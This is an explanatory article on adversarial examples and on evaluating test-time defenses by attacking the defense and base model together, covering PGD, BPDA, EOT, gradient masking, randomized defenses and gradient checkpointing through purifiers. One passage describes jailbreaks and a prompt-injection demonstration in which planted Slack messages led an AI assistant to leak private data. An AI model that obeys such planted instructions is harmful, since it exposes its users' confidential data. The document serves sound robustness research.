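# Attacking a test-time defense and its base model as one classifier

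## Adversarial examples, defenses at test time and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the classic case, an altered photograph looks the same to a person, but a program that labelled the original correctly labels the new version an ostrich. Engineers can respond by training the model differently, or by leaving the trained model alone and adding computation each time it is used, such as a filter that cleans the picture first. This added computation is called a test-time defense, and the trained model is called the base model.

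An attacker who knows about the filter can attack it and the base model together. The two still turn a picture into a label, so they form a single classifier, which may have adversarial examples of its own. It is hard to tell from a test score whether a defense removes those examples or only makes them harder to find, partly because of how researchers measure robustness.

### Classifiers, budgets and margins

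A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. For images, $x$ is a row of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $x$ has 3,072 numbers. A neural network classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each label and returns the label with the highest score.

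Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would switch its label, and for every network and sample they studied, they found a change that a person could hardly see. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits almost unreadable left accuracy at 51%, while tailored changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%.

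*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score, a weighted sum of the input numbers, to explain why random noise is so much weaker than an adversarial perturbation. If each of $n$ numbers is shifted by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, weights of size 0.1 and shifts of 8/255 raise the score by about 9.6. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.17.

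Measuring robustness requires a limit on how much the attacker may change the input, called the perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. For images, this is usually an $\ell_\infty$ budget, which caps the change to each colour value separately. A budget of 8/255 lets each value, on a scale from 0 to 255, move up or down by at most 8. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such budgets match real attackers poorly, but defend them because they are exactly defined and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

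Given a budget, the worst-case loss of a classifier is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is the attacker's change and $L$ is a loss, which is higher for worse answers. The quantity is the loss on each input under the most damaging change that the budget allows, averaged over inputs. If $L$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then one minus this quantity is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under the worst allowed change.

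The same facts have a second description, in terms of distance. The margin at an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the answer wrong:

$$\mathrm{margin}(x,y) = \min\{\,\|\delta\|_\infty : f(x+\delta)\neq y\,\}.$$

An input the classifier already gets wrong has margin zero. Robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs whose margin exceeds $\epsilon$, so a defense makes a model more robust at that budget only if it raises some margins above $\epsilon$.

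Both definitions are precise, but nobody can compute either quantity exactly for all but the smallest networks. Ordinary accuracy is easy to estimate from a few hundred samples, but a maximum over every possible change to 3,072 numbers is hard to estimate, so researchers run an attack and record how often it succeeds.

### How an attacker searches

An attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including the network's weights and how any defense works. Black-box access is more limited, and at minimum lets the attacker only submit inputs and see the resulting labels. Carlini and colleagues argue that white-box testing should be the default, based on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should assume the adversary knows how the mechanism works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. By this standard, a defense may keep secret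 the random numbers it draws afresh on each run, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

The basic white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) proposed as the reference attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It uses the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each input number increases.

1. Start from the original image plus a random change inside the budget.
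2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a number has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, pull it back to the limit (this is the projection).
5. Go back to step 2, for tens or hundreds of rounds. If the label still hasn't changed, try again from another random start.

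In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, each round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y)\big).$$

An earlier attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues ran the many-step version from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that the search might miss isolated points with higher loss.

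A PGD attack with badly chosen settings makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore built AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It is a fixed set of two self-adjusting PGD variants, another gradient-based attack and an attack that uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and nearly all scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

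Attacks that use no gradients query the model at many nearby points and use the changes in its scores to estimate which way to move, though some need only the label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a substitute model, without querying the target, and then tries it on the target. This relies on transferability, which *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines as the capacity of such examples to mislead models with other architectures and training data. Transferability varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues swapped examples among six small digit classifiers, the error rates on the receiving models ranged from 2% to 87%.

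### Adversarial training

The usual defense is adversarial training, in which each training step attacks the current model and then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause.

In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on fast-gradient examples, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%. This fits the linear explanation, since noise seldom points in a harmful direction and the model therefore learns little about those directions from it.

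On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy in 2017. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that the 98 models RobustBench lists for that setting average 53.44%. The best of them reaches 75.28%, so after years of progress it still fails on about a quarter of the images. Its robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 93.6% compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

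Adversarial training also requires the developer to specify the attacker's options in advance, a limitation that matters more outside image classification. A developer can specify a pixel budget in one line. But as Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, nobody can search the space of possible text attacks beforehand, so developers end up training against known attacks while attackers look for new ones.

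### Defenses that run at test time

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-test nine such defenses and sort them by what they alter.

Input purification is meant to remove the attacker's change from an image before the base model receives it. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model that has learned how probable different pixel values are in ordinary images, and shifts the input image towards more probable values.

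Model adaptation adjusts the network to the input without changing the input. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages stored from training (batch normalisation statistics). An adaptive defense can recompute those averages from the images at test time.

Randomised averaging runs the base model on many differently altered copies of one input and takes a consensus of the outputs. In randomised smoothing, the best-known form, the alteration is random noise. For example, the base model might classify a hundred noisy copies of a picture, and the defense then returns the most frequent label.

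With language models, the added computation can be text. A reasoning model generates intermediate text, called a reasoning chain, before its final answer. A longer chain uses more inference compute, the computation a model does on one input when it is used. If a prompt asks the model to multiply two numbers but also contains text pushing it to answer 42, the model can work through the multiplication before answering. Zaremba and colleagues varied the inference compute of two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and measured how often attacks succeeded, without adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

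Attacks on language models differ from pixel noise. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer's policies forbid. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model processes on a user's behalf, such as a web page or a message. Zaremba and colleagues cite a demonstration in which instructions planted in a public Slack channel led Slack's AI assistant to leak confidential data from private channels. Neither kind of attack has a natural $\epsilon$, because a jailbreak need not resemble any harmless prompt. Instead of using a distance, the experiments report how the attack's success rate varies with the attacker's effort, measured, for instance, by prompt length or number of attempts.

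### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack produces an input within the budget that fools the model, and anyone can verify this by running the model on it. The distance between that input and the original is an upper bound on the margin at the original. A failed attack proves nothing about the margin, because the search may have missed a fooling input.

Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the true value, and how close the two are depends on the attack. If an attack fools a classifier on 400 of 1,000 test images, the classifier's true robust accuracy on the full set is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that bound. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap "obscurity", defining it as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack achieves.

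Croce and Hein describe how multiplying all of a network's logits by a large constant causes gradient masking, in which the attacker's gradients become useless although the inputs that fool the network are unchanged. The scaling doesn't change any label or any input's distance to the decision boundary. But for a correctly classified input, the probability of the correct label rises to almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss shrinks until computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in. On one published CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein found that almost every component of the gradient was zero. After they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack on what was in effect the same classifier gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

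Test-time defenses can produce the same effect unintentionally, because they add long loops, random draws and steps that have no derivative. Attackers have workarounds (BPDA for steps without a derivative, EOT for randomness), but an evaluation has to use them. Uesato and colleagues measured PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 75% against the strongest attack from its original evaluation, a transfer attack. A gradient-free attack on the purifier and base model together reduced it to 10%. The accuracy of a defense that randomly pads and resizes ImageNet photographs fell from 36% to 1% once the attack averaged over the random draws. An adversarially trained network held up under the same scrutiny, with 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under the gradient-free attack. Only 0.2% of images resisted PGD but not the gradient-free attack. Uesato and colleagues called that result far from conclusive,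 a caution that should apply to any failed attack, even a careful one.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that 13 defenses published after the 2019 evaluation guidelines from Carlini and colleagues were still less robust than reported. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack on a version of the defense that is deliberately built to be vulnerable. If the attack fails to break that version, its failure against the real defense is not evidence of robustness.

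When a new defense raises measured robust accuracy from 50% to 65%, we can't tell from that number alone whether the margin grew or the attack got worse.

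## Writing the defense and the model as one function

An attacker wants to know the margin of the system that people actually use. Suppose a purifier $g$ cleans each image and passes the result to a classifier $f$. The label that comes out is

$$F(x)=f(g(x)),$$

and the attacker needs a small change $\delta$ for which $f(g(x+\delta))\neq y$. It makes no difference whether $x+\delta$ would also fool $f$ on its own. The purifier may undo a change that fools $f$, and it may also turn a change that $f$ handles correctly into one that $f$ gets wrong.

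The composed function $F$ takes the same images as $f$ and returns labels from the same set, so the definitions of worst-case loss, margin and robust accuracy still apply with $F$ in place of $f$.

The same notation covers defenses that do more than clean an image once. An iterative purifier applies an update $u$ over and over, so $g(x)=u(u(\cdots u(x)))$, which is long but still a function of $x$. A defense that adapts the model computes new weights $A(\theta_0,x)$ from the original weights $\theta_0$ and the input, which gives

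$$F(x)=f_{A(\theta_0,x)}(x).$$

The image appears twice here, so an attacker who alters it changes both the network's input and the network itself. If the defense draws random numbers $r$ on each run, the output is $F(x,r)$. A detector that refuses suspicious images adds "reject" as a possible output, so the attacker needs a single image that both passes the detector and gets a wrong label.

Many adaptive defenses work on a batch of images at once. $F$ then maps the whole batch to a list of labels, and the attacker's input is whatever part of the batch they control. This allows an attack that isn't possible on a fixed classifier. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* describes an attack that plants a small fraction of malicious images in a batch and makes the adapted model misclassify other, unaltered images in it. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*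 (2026) studies a version in which the attacker can choose which of the other images to target. An image can therefore have a large margin against changes to its own pixels and still get the wrong label because of the other images in the batch.

### Early attacks on whole defenses

The idea developed in papers about breaking defenses. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke ten detection methods by choosing a suitable loss function for each. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts, they also sorted attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker knows the classifier's parameters but nothing about the detector, so can only attack $f$. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters of both and can attack $F$. An attacker between these two knows how the detector works but not its parameters, and has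 to rely on examples that transfer.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) wrote the defended classifier explicitly as $f(g(x))$. The paper examined nine defenses from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Its attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits each defense's own paper had set for attackers.

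One of the seven was PixelDefend, the purifier that shifts images towards more probable pixel values. The PixelDefend paper had dismissed an attack on the whole system because it took a lot of computation and because useful gradients vanish over so many steps. Athalye and colleagues used a simple substitute for the purifier's derivative, and accuracy fell to 9%, from a claimed 46%. Adversarial images still existed with the purifier in place but were harder to compute. The same paper argues that a slower attack doesn't count as extra robustness if, for example, generating adversarial examples takes one second against one defense and ten seconds against another, but the two are otherwise equally robust.

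Their definition of an adaptive attack is still good. The attacker starts work after the defense is completely specified, uses any knowledge they have of it, and is restricted only by the threat model (the stated conditions, such as the attacker's budget and kind of access). If the defenders then change anything, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and someone has to design a new one.

By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with some adaptive evaluation, yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen that they took from leading conferences. For most of the thirteen, accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the entire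 defense wherever it is differentiable and including every component if possible, especially pre-processing. They needed no new techniques, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### A lower bound on the composed margin

How much a purifier helps depends partly on how far apart it can push two similar images. The Lipschitz constant of $g$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

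$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_\infty \le L\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

for every image $x$ and every change $\delta$. If $L$ is 2, the purifier at most doubles the size of a change.

Suppose now that $x+\delta$ fools the composed function. Then $f$ gets $g(x+\delta)$ wrong, so by the definition of a margin $g(x+\delta)$ lies at least $\mathrm{margin}_f(g(x))$ away from $g(x)$. But the distance between them is at most $L\|\delta\|_\infty$. So $L\|\delta\|_\infty$ is at least $\mathrm{margin}_f(g(x))$ for every $\delta$ that fools $F$, including the smallest, and dividing by $L$ gives

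$$\mathrm{margin}_F(x)\;\ge\;\frac{\mathrm{margin}_f(g(x))}{L}.$$

The margin on the right is $f$'s margin at the cleaned image $g(x)$, which may differ considerably from its margin at $x$. A purifier that never enlarges a change to its input ($L=1$) can still lower the system's margin if it moves $x$ closer to a decision boundary.

The guarantee tends to be weak for long loops. If each of 50 updates can enlarge a change by 10%, $L$ may be as high as $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. With that value, the bound guarantees less than a hundredth of $f$'s margin at the cleaned image.

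The bound can also be far too pessimistic. It allows for an attacker who can push the purifier's output in any direction, but $f$ only receives images that $g$ can output. If $g$ can't output the nearby images that $f$ misclassifies, the attacker can't use them.

This is the hope behind purifiers that replace an image with the closest one a generative model can produce. Defense-GAN does this for handwritten digits. Athalye and colleagues found images that the generator can produce and that closely resemble the originals, but that $f$ misclassifies. A perfect version of the defense would leave such an image unchanged. The real defense searches imperfectly and alters the image slightly, and a separate attack that accounted for this succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining robustness came from flaws in the search, since the generator could still produce images that $f$ misclassifies.

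### An example with two numbers

Suppose the input is two numbers, $(z_1,z_2)$, and the correct label is the sign of $z_1$. The base model $f$ returns the sign of the score $z_1+10z_2$, so it gives ten times as much weight to $z_2$, which has nothing to do with the label. The attacker starts from the input $(1,0)$ and may change each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. Against $f$ alone, the best attack lowers both coordinates by $\epsilon$, which reduces the score from 1 to $1-11\epsilon$. The score reaches zero at $\epsilon=1/11$, so the margin is about 0.091.

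The table gives the margin of the composed function for several choices of $g$, along with what the bound guarantees.

| What $g$ does | Score that decides the label | Margin of $F$ at (1, 0) | Guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $z_1+10z_2$ | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Sets $z_2$ to zero | $z_1$ | 1 | 0.091 |
| Rounds both to steps of 0.01 | rounded $z_1$ + 10 × rounded $z_2$ | 0.095 | nothing |
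| Divides $z_1$ by 4 | $z_1/4+10z_2$ | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Flips the sign of $z_2$ | $z_1-10z_2$ | 0.091 | 0.091 |

Setting $z_2$ to zero is a real defense. The attacker now has to push $z_1$ to zero, where the correct label changes, so no classifier could do better. The bound is too low by a factor of eleven because it still counts changes to $z_2$, which the defense removes. The defense works because its designer knew which coordinate carried the label and which one the attacker would exploit, and nobody knows this for photographs.

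Rounding barely changes the margin. When both shifts are just under 0.095, they round to 0.09 and the score is positive (0.01). Just past 0.095, they round to 0.10 and the score drops to −0.1. But the rounded score is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. At a budget of 0.1, projected gradient descent never leaves its starting point, and a random start has only about a 1% chance of already fooling the classifier. The system would therefore probably appear robust in an evaluation with a few random starts. An attacker who ignores the rounding and follows the gradient of $f$ reaches $(0.9,-0.1)$, which rounding leaves unchanged and which gets the wrong label. The bound guarantees nothing here because two inputs on either side of a rounding threshold can be arbitrarily close and still round to values 0.01 apart, so no finite $L$ exists.

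Dividing $z_1$ by 4 makes $F$ easier to fool than $f$. This $g$ doesn't enlarge any change, but it shrinks the signal that the label depends on and leaves the fragile coordinate unchanged. At a budget of 0.05, no change fools $f$ by itself, but lowering both coordinates by 0.05 fools $F$. Testing only the base model would miss this weakness, which the defense introduced.

Flipping the sign of $z_2$ makes transfer attacks fail without changing the margin. The best attack on $f$ lowers both coordinates, which raises the score of $F$ to $1+9\epsilon$. Because this score increases with $\epsilon$, $F$ stays correct and a transfer test would record perfect robustness at every budget. An attacker who knows about the flip raises $z_2$ instead and succeeds at a budget of 0.091.

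Researchers still publish measurements of this kind. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, compare purifiers in what they call a practical, non-adaptive setting, computing the adversarial images against the classifier alone. The comparison shows how the purifiers perform against attackers who don't know that a purifier is there. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tests a defense called SAFER with perturbations computed on a separate substitute model. Switching to a different, stronger attack on the substitute hardly changed the result (73.10% accuracy against 73.31%), and the paper treats this as a sign that the protection isn't specific to one attack. In the flipped example, though, every competent attack on $f$ would also give the same accuracy, 100%. The paper does limit its claim to transferred attacks, and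 it calls a fully adaptive attacker an open challenge.

### Does the defender move last?

A common argument for adaptive defenses is that the defender moves last. An ordinary classifier stays fixed while the attacker studies it, but a test-time defender acts after the attacked images arrive, so it can respond to them.

Game theory gives the claim a precise form. Let $h$ be the model that the defender uses, $V'$ the attacked images together with their correct labels, and $L(h,V')$ the resulting loss. If the defender has to commit to a model before the attacker moves, the outcome is a minimax: the smallest worst-case loss over all models. If the defender can choose after seeing the attack, it is a maximin. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, use a standard inequality to show that the defender never does worse in the second game:

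$$\max_{V'}\,\min_{h}\,L(h,V')\;\le\;\min_{h}\,\max_{V'}\,L(h,V').$$

To see why, take any model and any set of attacked images. The best model for those images does at least as well on them as the given model, which does at least as well on them as in its worst case. For example, suppose a defender has two models, A and B, and an image has two attacked versions, $a$ and $b$. Model A fails only on $a$, and model B fails only on $b$. If the defender commits to a model first, the attacker can choose the version it fails on, but a defender who chooses after the attack can always pick the model that classifies the image correctly.

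To pick the right model for an attacked image, the defender needs the correct label, which is what the system is supposed to predict. Chen, Guo and colleagues prove that if the available models are flexible enough to fit any labelling, the maximin loss is zero, because for any attacked batch, some model fits it perfectly. They acknowledge that this gives no insight into whether a good defense algorithm exists, because an algorithm gets only the images.

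A real defender follows a procedure, $\Gamma$, that takes the unlabelled attacked images $U'$ and returns an adapted model. The designers wrote $\Gamma$ beforehand, and a white-box attacker knows it. The attacker's problem is therefore

$$\max_{V'}\,L\big(\Gamma(U'),V'\big).$$

If the defense handles one image at a time and uses no randomness, "adapt to $x$, then classify $x$" is an ordinary function from images to labels. The attacker can run it in advance on any image to see the result. If some procedure answered $a$ with model B and $b$ with model A, it would amount to a fixed classifier that gets both right. The defender adapts after the attacker chooses an image, but the rule for adapting was fixed before the attack began. Adaptation may still produce a better function than the base model, but whether it does depends on margins, not on the order of play.

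Chen, Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem in favour of adaptation. They construct a classification task with so little training data that every fixed classifier has an error rate of nearly one half under attack. An adaptive procedure gets its error close to zero on the same task. It builds two classifiers around the attacked input, one for each possible label, and keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes on held-out training data.

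The task has a single test input and the procedure draws no fresh random numbers, so the whole procedure is a fixed classifier computed from the training data. The lower bound for fixed classifiers should therefore apply to it too. The proof avoids this bound by assuming that the reserved data is independent of the attacked input. The argument seems to need that assumption, but the threat model doesn't justify it, because the attacker has the training data. If that reading is right, the advantage comes from keeping data secret from the attacker.

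Attacks on working systems also count against the idea that moving last is enough. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by largely the same group, attacked three published defenses. URejectron keeps a fixed classifier and learns which inputs to reject. Some barely visible perturbations got past it and caused large errors. The other two defenses change the network. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) retrains it on the stored training examples most similar to the incoming image. Defensive entropy minimization (DENT) adjusts some of its normalisation parameters to make its predictions on the incoming images more decisive.

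Such defenses are awkward to attack because the adapted model doesn't exist until the defense receives the attacked images. Images that fool the current model may not fool the model once it has adapted to them. The attack therefore looks for images that fool many possible models.

1. Attack the base model to get a first set of images.
2. Run the defense on those images and keep the adapted model.
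3. Search for a new set of images that fools all the models kept so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then submit the set that did the most damage.

On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary base model, RMC kept 94.2% accuracy against examples transferred from the base model but only 8.0% against this attack. With an adversarially trained base model, its accuracy under the attack was 39.6%, below the 44.3% of that base model with no defense. The DENT paper had reported gains of more than 20 points over adversarially trained models. In tests on seven such models, DENT's lowest measured accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below the base model's to 2.4 points above.

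Step 3 can make a large difference. Chen and colleagues also built a defense that trains a new network on the attacked batch, using a technique for adapting to unfamiliar data. Attacking only the latest model reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54%, while attacking all the models trained so far reduced it to 5.5%.

Moving last helps the defender more when the response depends on something the attacker can't compute. In the earlier example, a defender who chooses between models A and B by coin toss after the attacked image arrives loses half the time instead of every time. Chen, Wu and colleagues tried a version of this in which the defender adversarially trains a new network from scratch for each batch, with fresh random numbers. They attacked ten such networks together and then tested the images on an eleventh. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.1%, compared with 45.3% for one fixed network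 trained in the usual way, which they call somewhat surprising. The 54.1% is still an upper bound, and the fixed network faced a direct attack while the new one faced only transferred images. As they describe it, the retraining doesn't use the attacked batch, so the benefit comes from keeping the random draw secret. The defender could equally well train a pool of networks in advance and pick one at random, as long as the attacker never saw them.

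For a defense that changes over time, the result also depends on what the attacker can observe and control. The RMC figures above are for an attacker who can't see the adapted weights. In the group's earlier tests, the attacker could attack the network after it had adapted to 100 attacked images, and RMC's accuracy with an adversarially trained base model was 16.8%. According to Chen, Wu and colleagues, an attacker who can collect many images and send them in the worst possible order breaks DENT completely.

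By contrast, *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that it is unrealistic to assume the attacker can access the current weights when a model updates constantly. It gives the attacker only the initial weights and counts every query towards the attack budget, yet still reports attacks that do more damage than those from earlier threat models. An evaluation therefore has to state which parts of the defense's memory and the input stream the attacker controls, because those are arguments of $F$.

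### Repeated tries against a random defense

When the defense is randomized, the same attacked image may fool the system on one run and not on the next. Let $p$ be the probability that the image fools the system on a single run. The attacker can't predict the random numbers, so they look for an image that makes $p$ large. The evaluation still has to define what counts as a successful attack, and that definition can determine whether a defense looks strong or useless.

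Take an image with $p=0.1$. On average the attack works 10% of the time. If the defense instead runs eleven times and returns the majority label, as randomized smoothing does with many more runs, then in a two-label problem the answer is wrong about 0.03% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image to the single-run system $k$ times and needs only one success has a probability of

$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

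which is 65% for ten independent tries and passes 90% at 22.

The strictest standard requires a wrong answer on all ten runs. An image with $p=0.5$ meets it about once in a thousand attempts, though it almost always produces at least one wrong answer in ten runs. Even by this standard, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to below 10% for stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and to zero for random resizing and padding.

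The right count depends on the use. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If the site locks the account after three attempts, the chance of at least one success at $p=0.1$ is 27%. A system that combines many video frames before it acts is closer to the majority case, so $F$ should include the vote.

The 65% figure also assumes that each try has the same 10% chance of success, independently of the others. A 10% success rate across a test set doesn't establish this, because the attack may succeed on every run for one image in ten and never for the other nine, in which case ten tries still give 10%. To distinguish the two cases, an evaluation has to run each attacked image many times and report $p$ for each image. The tries are also not independent if the defense derives its random numbers from the image, because resubmitting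 an identical image then gives an identical answer. An attacker can get round that by changing a pixel slightly between tries.

The margin of a random defense depends on the number of tries in the same way. The smallest change that makes $p$ reach one half may be much larger than the smallest change that makes it reach one tenth, and the smaller change is usually enough for an attacker with ten tries.

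## Computing an attack gradient through the whole pipeline

Projected gradient descent requires computing how the loss changes with each number in the raw input. In a defended system, the defense alters that input before the classifier receives it, so the attacker also has to work out how a small change to a pixel affects the defense's output. If every step of the defense has a usable derivative, the chain rule gives the exact gradient. Otherwise, the attacker has to approximate it.

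### The 2018 study of nine defenses

Attackers still rely mostly on three techniques that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018 against nine ICLR defenses, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Their paper describes three ways a defense can spoil gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because a step such as rounding has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients come from randomized defenses, where the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long loops, where the chain rule multiplies so many derivatives that the product ends up close to zero or enormous.

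Each problem has its own remedy. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces an unusable derivative with a substitute. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over random runs. Reparameterization rewrites the search so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate the loop. The table gives the outcome for all nine defenses, but it doesn't rank them, because datasets and budgets differ between rows.

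| Defense | What it does | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | BPDA, EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbouring examples | Confident errors on the base model | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off parts of the network | EOT | 0% |
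| Random resizing and padding | Rescales the image and adds a border | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Shifts the image towards more probable pixel values | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest generated one | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images | PGD | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on images that fooled an earlier model | Iterative attack | 15% |

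Only the last two rows held up to the robustness their papers had claimed, and neither defense adds anything at test time. The neighbour-distance detector fell to an attack that ignored it. Its score depends on which stored examples are nearest, and these change as the image moves, so following the gradient of the score led nowhere. Athalye and colleagues instead made images that the base model misclassified with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as harmless, against 98% of unaltered images. (Its designers had offered it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense.)

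The paper also lists signs that an attack's gradients are bad: a single-step attack beats a many-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random guessing finds fooling images that the gradient attack missed, or a larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

### Differentiating the real pipeline

When the defense has usable derivatives, the attacker should use them. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) recommend differentiating the full defense directly and approximating the gradient only if memory runs out.

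Suppose a purifier applies an update $u$ to the image $K$ times, so that $x_0=x$ and $x_{k+1}=u(x_k)$, and the classifier receives $x_K$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = J_0^\top J_1^\top\cdots J_{K-1}^\top\,\nabla_{x_K}L(f(x_K),y).$$

Here $J_k$ is the Jacobian of the update at $x_k$, a table of how much each output number changes with each input number. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the table would have over nine million entries, so software never builds it in full. Instead, the software takes the gradient at the classifier's input and carries it back through the updates one at a time.

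Computing this gradient requires storing the network's internal values (activations) from every update, so memory use grows in proportion to $K$. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), tracking five updates of a 2 GB purifier on 256 × 256 images takes up to 25 GB. At that rate, 100 updates would need nearly 500 GB.

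Checkpointing avoids most of this storage by computing some things twice. For 100 updates, it works as follows.

1. Divide the updates into 10 segments of 10.
2. Run the defense forward and store only the image at the start of each segment.
3. Take the last segment, rerun its 10 updates from the stored image, and this time keep all the activations.
4. Carry the gradient back through that segment and discard its activations.
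5. Do the same for the segment before it, until the gradient reaches the raw input.

Memory then holds 10 stored images and the activations of 10 updates, instead of the activations of 100. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the method for training deep networks in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*. With $n$ layers split into $k$ segments, memory grows as $n/k+k$, which is smallest at $k=\sqrt n$. Memory use for a 1,000-layer network fell from 48 GB to 7 GB. The method requires one extra forward pass, and since a backward pass takes nearly twice as long as a forward one, the whole computation takes about a third longer. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a simple periodic version built in, according to *Optimal checkpointing for heterogeneous chains* (2019).

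The square-root rule assumes that a stored state takes as much memory as a layer's activations. In a purifier, the state between two updates is only an image, so an attacker can store all of these states and recompute the activations for one update at a time. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) did this for diffusion purifiers, which remove an attacker's change by adding noise and then denoising in many small steps. Memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps on one GPU, while storing all the activations didn't scale to 30 steps.

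Checkpointing gives the same gradient as ordinary backpropagation if the rerun uses the same random numbers as the first run. Otherwise, the recomputed activations would belong to a different run of the defense.

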